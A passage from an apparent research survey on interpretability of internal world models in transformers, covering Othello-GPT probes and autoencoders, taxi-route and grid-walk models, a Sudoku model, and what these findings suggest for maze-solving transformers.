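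Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, measured how well autoencoders recover the board in the original eight-layer model. They used two scores, both based on F1:

- Coverage looks for the single feature that best matches each fact, such as "there is a black disc on D3", and averages the scores over 128 such facts.
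- Board reconstruction first picks out every feature that is almost never active when a given fact is false, and then predicts the whole board from these features together.

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

High reconstruction with low coverage suggests that many features represent a tile only in certain situations. For example, a feature that was active exactly when D3 and D4 both had discs would never give a false positive for a disc on D3. If D4 had a disc in half of the positions where D3 did, the feature would miss the other half, for an F1 of 0.67. Several such features together could still cover every case.

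In Terry, by contrast, one feature almost perfectly indicates one connection, probably because each position holds less information. After 30 moves, an Othello board holds 34 discs, and a single activation has to represent them all. The sparsity penalty then favours features for common combinations of discs over a separate feature for each disc. At a semicolon in the maze text, the activation has only one new connection to represent. Training an autoencoder at jirpy's path marker, where 35 connections are present at once, would be a fairer comparison and would probably produce much messier features than Terry's.

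The random-weights row is the kind of baseline that the maze autoencoders still lack. The trained network clearly did better than the random-weights baseline, especially on reconstruction.

### A board or many local rules?

For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 tiles right with the earliest layer at which Othello-GPT's top moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The result complicates the simple account suggested by the success of the edits, in which early layers compute the board and later layers use it to work out the legal moves.

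Requiring the whole board is a strict standard, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with only 90 per cent of the tiles, and then with only the tiles that made each move legal. The pattern remained. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a network could do well without using the full board. Yet editing the model's internal board after move 30 still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They propose that the model has several circuits for the same job, or that simple circuits make a first guess in the early layers, which the board then refines.

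The model is also least reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 per cent at move 58. The probes' accuracy also drops towards the end, but nobody knows whether the model needs the board less then or has more trouble computing it.

In 2024, researchers who analysed some of Othello-GPT's neurons (the individual units of its feed-forward networks) argued that it computes the board through a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. The rule doesn't check the colours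 of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it.

Othello-GPT has to compute the current board from all the moves at once. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They trained decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from facts about the board, such as who owns each tile and which discs have just flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation. The model's accuracy stayed high when they replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, but fell sharply when they deleted those neurons.

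In a more specific test, the researchers chose a square that can become legal through several patterns of discs. They deleted the neurons tied to one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the square legal with positions where a different one did. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of the first group and 7.9 per cent of the second. The neurons contribute to the patterns they respond to, but in most cases the model still gave the square a substantial probability, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of other mechanisms. The trees also leave out circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones, because these don't follow local rules.

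Othello-GPT's reliance on heuristics does not refute the claim that it represents a board. The rules in layers 5 and 6, such as "this tile is empty, the next is yours and the one after it is mine", need the states of the tiles as input. Edits to unreachable boards also worked at least as well as other edits, though a network that only matched familiar sequences of moves would have had trouble with them. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data, and a board assembled by hundreds of crude rules can meet that definition. The heuristics are better evidence against the idea that the model has learned Othello's rules in a compact, general form.

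There is also some evidence that the tiles share a common structure. A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of the three states of each tile. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead fitted one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix $B$. The score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

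$$r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

Every square therefore shares the same three state vectors. This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with just over half as many parameters as the separate probes, and the separate probes' directions could be recovered from it. Edits based on it produced almost no errors, even when they changed several tiles at once. Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for every test case, so the near-zero figure may somewhat understate the errors if they kept the best strength each time.

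The same kind of probe would suit jirpy, with one vector for each cell and one for each of the four directions. If it matched the accuracy of the 144 separate wall probes, that would be evidence that jirpy represents the walls as parts of one grid.

### Other models and other training games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object to relying on probes because they can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network organises its information overall. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They then learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, and the mapped activations had cosine similarities of up to 97.2 per cent with the other model's.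 They consider this stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than the earlier probing results.

Yuan and Søgaard compared models that had trained on only 20,000 games each, and at that stage 27 to 38 per cent of the models' next moves on random games were illegal. Two models that get the rules wrong so often may resemble each other without either having an accurate board, for instance because they read the same moves and make similar predictions. Yuan and Søgaard also didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use what they share.

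The training games seem to matter more than the choice of model. Li and colleagues trained a second copy of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, and 5.17 per cent of its predicted moves were illegal. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues later found that the championship model could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not do this. Replacing a small fraction of the championship model's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid.

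Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, took a model trained on real Othello games and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. They used its attention to reconstruct a graph, for each game, of which moves had made later moves possible. The model was more likely to predict a legal next move when its attention encoded such a graph with high confidence. They call this encoded structure a causal world model, whereas Spies and colleagues use the phrase for a representation that changes the output when edited. Rohekar and colleagues found a correlation between attention and errors, and did not edit the model's representations.

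### Which doubts apply to mazes

The argument that a network assembles its world model from unreliable rules applies only weakly to the connections in a maze. The input lists each connection in full, and the network can recognise it from just the two cells before the semicolon. Later entries in the list never change a connection, whereas an Othello disc can change colour many times. This is probably why the connections are already represented after layer 0, while Othello-GPT's representation of the board becomes more accurate over most of its eight layers.

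The late-game finding applies better to mazes. A maze model can follow a corridor without a full map, just as Othello-GPT can predict legal moves without the full board when almost every empty tile is legal. Researchers could run the same test on jirpy by recording, at each step of a path, the earliest layer at which the probes correctly decode the relevant passages and the earliest layer at which the correct next cell is the most probable. The comparison would be most informative at forks, since a model that predicted the correct branch before the probes could read its map would have to be relying on something other than that map.

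The variety of training data may matter for maze transformers too. Othello-GPT learned its most reliable board representation from random games, which contain a much wider range of positions than expert games. The closest parallel among the maze models is hallway, which was trained only on corridors and showed no clear linear map, although it also differs from jirpy in other ways.

Another Othello experiment could help explain why jirpy's paths cross walls. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. Even without labelled examples, how far the activation moves between turns gave some warning of an illegal move, with a score of about 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. If a probe on jirpy could detect that the last step had crossed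 a wall, the model's map probably included the wall and the model produced a path through it anyway. If no probe could, a faulty or missing map would be the more likely cause.

A maze model would most plausibly use a bag of heuristics to choose a route, a task that Othello-GPT doesn't have. It might pick branches with rules such as "avoid a neighbour that leads nowhere" or "prefer the side the target is on", which work in many mazes but not all. Singh and colleagues' decision trees could help identify such rules in Stan or Terry, with the current cell, the target and the nearby connections as inputs. If the model uses such rules, deleting the neurons behind one of them should cause mistakes mainly at forks where that rule applies.

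## Internal maps in transformers trained on taxi routes, grid walks and Sudoku

A model may write an illegal route because its map is bad or because it uses a good map badly. The clearest attempt to distinguish these causes involves transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. One group judged a model's map from its routes, and another group later examined the same model's activations.

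### Judging a map by its routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built their training data from records of New York taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and then one compass direction per move. It never names the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out its position from the moves. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths calculated with distances altered to imitate traffic, and on random walks.

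The models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of origins and destinations. Linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

However, legal moves can be weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 discs. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

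They therefore tested whether a model treats equivalent situations alike. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. The random-walk model passed in half of the situations, and the shortest-path model in a tenth.

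The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one when a route contained an illegal move. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

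### A faithful map inside the same model

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

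To test whether the model uses these directions, they put the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its destination. They then subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for another intersection, T, from which a different move reaches the destination. If the model relies on the directions, it should choose the move that is correct at T.

The edit produced that move in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes. Adding the directions of random intersections produced it in 8 per cent, and it never occurred without an edit. The researchers tuned the edit's strength on the same 200 scenes, so the 93 per cent is probably slightly too high. But in a test on all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of intersections. Directions taken from linear probes worked in at most 59 per cent of scenes.

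The model also represents which streets connect the intersections. The researchers inserted the direction representing an intersection and then gave the model a legal move. In 76.6 per cent of cases, the direction that grew most, out of 4,516, was the one representing the correct next intersection.

### How overlapping features cause illegal turns

The model packs these directions into a small part of its 1,600-dimensional residual stream, where 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of their variation. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees. A strong signal for one intersection therefore also raises the scores of others. If $w$ is the strength of the signal for the true position, and $\theta$ is the angle between its direction and that of a wrong intersection, the true one leads by

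$$w\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The wrong intersection can score higher if unrelated activity in the same dimensions, which Beckmann and colleagues call noise, exceeds this lead. If the cosine is 0.38, the lead is 316 at a signal strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals. At a strength of 244, the median for one common type of failure, the lead is only 151.

The signal is weaker in situations that were rare in training. The median distance from origin to destination was 9 moves in the training rides and 32 in the rides used to reconstruct the map. A model trained on random walks also takes wandering routes, so on these longer trips it is often still far from its destination late in the ride. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary states but 5.4 per cent of the test states, and they accounted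 for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

When the model confuses two intersections, its next move is usually still legal, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The model also reads its position from several earlier points in the ride, which helps it recover.

In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest direction was that of a wrong intersection, and it overlapped with the right one. In another quarter, the right direction was still the strongest, but the others raised the probability of illegal moves. In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the strongest direction had almost nothing in common with the right one. Removing the noise at a single layer cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

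In the most direct test, the researchers added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a harder test, which forced the taxi onto unlikely detours, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. These results show that the later layers can use the map when the position signal is strong. The researchers supplied the correct position, so it is still unclear whether the model could strengthen the signal on its own. The remaining failures on detours suggest that a weak position signal is not the only problem.

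A model can fail the test of equivalent routes even when it recognises that both routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, along the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

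These results are consistent with the measurements of Vafa and colleagues, who judge whether a model has recovered a world by its outputs. It must be able to produce every valid sequence and no invalid ones, and this model fails. But it was wrong to infer a bad internal map from bad routes. Random errors may have been a poor comparison because they change isolated moves, whereas a model that has mistaken its position can make further errors as a result.

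### Could maze models cross walls for a similar reason?

Nobody has tested whether interference between features explains why maze models cross walls. The taxi results make this explanation plausible, since the maze model jirpy crosses walls far more often on 7×7 mazes, which are denser than those it trained on.

The cause couldn't be quite the same, because a maze path names every cell it visits, so the model doesn't have to work out its position from a list of moves. Interference would more likely affect how the model represents the passages. A 7×7 lattice has only 84 possible connections, few enough for each to have its own direction at right angles to the others, even in jirpy's 256 dimensions, although other information shares that space. At jirpy's path marker, dozens of connections may be represented at once, and a weak signal for one wall could be lost among them.

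One could compare the strength of a wall's signal just before jirpy steps through the wall with its strength when jirpy does not. Spies and colleagues already have features for single connections in the model Terry. One could strengthen the features for connections that exist in the maze and count the illegal steps before and after, which would be the equivalent of reinforcing the taxi's position.

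A rival explanation is that the map is fine and the model breaks the rules to reach the target. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player writes a series of equations combining given numbers to reach a target. Most of the calculation errors came in the last equation, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote a false equation that seemed to reach it. Jirpy's jumps through walls to the target look similar.

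A model may also never have learned to check its steps. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find paths through a fixed graph that is never in the input. They then added training sequences that start correctly, take one illegal step and end with an abort token, and trained the models only to predict that token. Choosing the next node depends on the current node and the target, but checking the last step requires combining the current node with the previous one. They prove that adding up a separate score for each node isn't enough for this check in general.

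After this training, the models attended much more to the previous node. On correct paths, the larger models gave it 2.52 times as much attention as the average of the other nodes in between, up from 0.88 times. At inference, an external program restarts the attempt whenever the model produces the abort token. In mazes, learning to flag illegal steps cut wall-crossing from 22.5 to 9.4 per cent. The result may not carry over to jirpy, because these mazes were fixed and stored in the models' weights. But it shows that a model can store enough information to find paths without recognising its own illegal steps.

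### Random walks teach a better map than shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other taxi models, including two smaller ones that Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks:

| Training routes | Parameters or vector size | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Rides without an illegal move | Detour rides that reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
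| Shortest paths | 89 million parameters | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 1.5 billion parameters | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion parameters | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, trained longer | vectors of 384 numbers | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, trained longer, extra objective | vectors of 384 numbers | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

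The shortest-path model is much smaller than the large random-walk model, so comparing 12.7 with 99.6 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The model trained on altered distances is a better comparison because it is the same size as the large random-walk model. It processed more training tokens in total (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion) but decodes only 17.1 per cent of intersections, so size is unlikely to explain the gap.

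The 12.7 per cent is the share of intersections that the method identifies at least nine times out of ten, not an average accuracy. A linear probe on the same model was right 92.3 per cent of the time, so the model has a good deal of information about its position. But edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only 20.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 35.5 per cent for the averaged directions. The shortest-path model seems to have a map, but a poorer one that it uses less.

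A likely reason, suggested in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, is that random data contains a wider variety of next steps. Random walks take a taxi down streets that no sensible route would use, and a model can do very well on shortest paths without learning about those streets. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of start and end points, but when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its moves with random legal ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 69 per cent.

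The training objective and training length also matter. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one. In one model, they added an objective in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. This encourages each vector to summarise everything the model needs from the past. The added objective raised probe accuracy from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent for identifying which intersection each street leads to.

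Results from the smaller models also show that a model can navigate better without having a better map. Intersections are about as easy to decode from these models as from the large random-walk model, but in the reconstruction test the small model with the ordinary objective mistakes its position about a third as often as the large one.

### Exploration and goal-seeking on a small grid

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* by Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compares exploration with goal-seeking on a 4×4 grid without walls. All the models use the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 124 million parameters. Each sequence alternates cell names and directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", and gives the cells new random names. A model can therefore learn the shape of the grid across sequences, but has to work out from each sequence which name belongs to which cell.

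One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another received a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, and learned to write a shortest path between two of them. The researchers then trained a copy of the second model further, giving it random walks instead, so that it had to find shortest paths from less orderly information.

The exploring model chose a correct next step 98.3 per cent of the time on 5×5 grids, which it had not been trained on. The shortest-path model solved every task of the type it had trained on, but only 3.6 per cent of paths from one edge of a 5×5 grid to the opposite edge. A copy of this model that was trained further did better, with 42.2 per cent on 5×5 grids overall.

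To compare how the models work, the researchers set the activations of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer at a time. They tested the exploring model on loops, where it had to name the cell at which the walk would close. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, its accuracy was close to zero when they removed the directions at early layers and 100 per cent when they removed them at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model had apparently combined the moves into positions and no longer needed the directions. Linear probes also decoded the cells' coordinates best at that layer.

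The two shortest-path models instead recovered gradually and depended on the directions through all 12 layers. Further training on random walks improved the copy's results but did not change this dependence.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration leads a model to build a map, while goal-seeking leads it to learn an algorithm that keeps retracing the path. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they measured the exploring model on loops and the others on shortest paths, where a model may need the directions for longer. But the result is consistent with the taxi models, where training on random walks also produced the more useful map.

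The exploring model doesn't always use its map either. With only two or three steps of context, it was always correct and strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent at about 11 steps and rose above 96 per cent after 30, as the preference for reversing disappeared.

### A fixed map and a new map in every prompt

The taxi models store a map of one city in their weights, since its streets never change. The maze models have to build a new map from each prompt. Only the lattice stays the same across mazes, and the embeddings of the model hallway reflect it. The grid models are in between, since the grid's shape is constant but the text determines where each name goes.

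It is risky to apply the findings on training data to mazes, because a taxi model can learn about a street only from routes that use it, whereas a maze model receives every passage in the adjacency list, whether or not the path uses it. All four maze models learned to output shortest paths, which in a taxi model would suggest a poor internal map. But Jirpy's wall probes and Terry's connection features show that shortest-path training doesn't prevent a maze model from representing passages away from the path.

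Random walks might still help the models use the map, because they would include the backtracking that the current training paths lack. Nobody has yet trained a copy of jirpy or Terry on random walks.

### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

A transformer's internal map can also be organised differently from the way a person would draw it. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps a computer program takes to solve Sudoku puzzles, including wrong guesses and backtracking. The model fully solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

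The first linear probes on the Sudoku model, one per cell, predicted each cell's content. At the token that ends the list of given digits, they were right at most 80 per cent of the time. Probes for whether a digit appeared anywhere in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, for all 243 combinations of digit and unit.

These facts suit the rules of the game. Let $r$, $c$ and $b$ be 1 if a digit is already in an empty cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is allowed in the cell exactly when

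$$r + c + b = 0$$

so a linear probe can read the allowed digits off the row, column and box facts. Probes for the allowed digits were indeed perfect in layers 4 to 6. The same facts don't determine what a filled cell contains. If a cell holds a 5, then 5 is in its row, column and box, but a 7 may be in all three as well, placed in other cells.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited them to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the row, column and box. The edit changed the model's top choice 99 per cent of the time, but the same edit at the earliest point they tested, before the representation had formed, did so almost as often. The size of the effect is better evidence. Editing after layer 4 lowered the score of the original choice by about 25, compared with 14 at the earliest point, and in 73 per cent of the layer 4 edits the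 new top choice was a valid placement on the original board.

They also traced part of how the model chooses its next move. When only one digit is possible in a cell, the middle layers rank that digit first among the nine in 98.8 per cent of cases. In the last layer, 91 neurons, each tied to one cell, then raise the scores of all nine digits for their cell. Disabling the neurons for a cell with only one possible digit lowered the probability of that digit by 0.59 and barely affected another such cell.

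The Sudoku result suggests that probes of maze models may test for the wrong features. Jirpy's wall probes, which follow the way a person would draw the maze, were good but imperfect, like the cell probes in Sudoku. Jirpy's middle layers might instead represent something closer to what a path requires, such as which cells lie beyond each passage. If probes for such facts were nearly perfect, walls would be more the researchers' way of describing the maze than the model's way of representing it.

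Terry's features suggest that connections are a natural unit just after layer 0. But the text already describes the maze as connections, and later layers may reorganise them. The autoencoders for Terry's layers 2 to 4 would be a good place to look for this.
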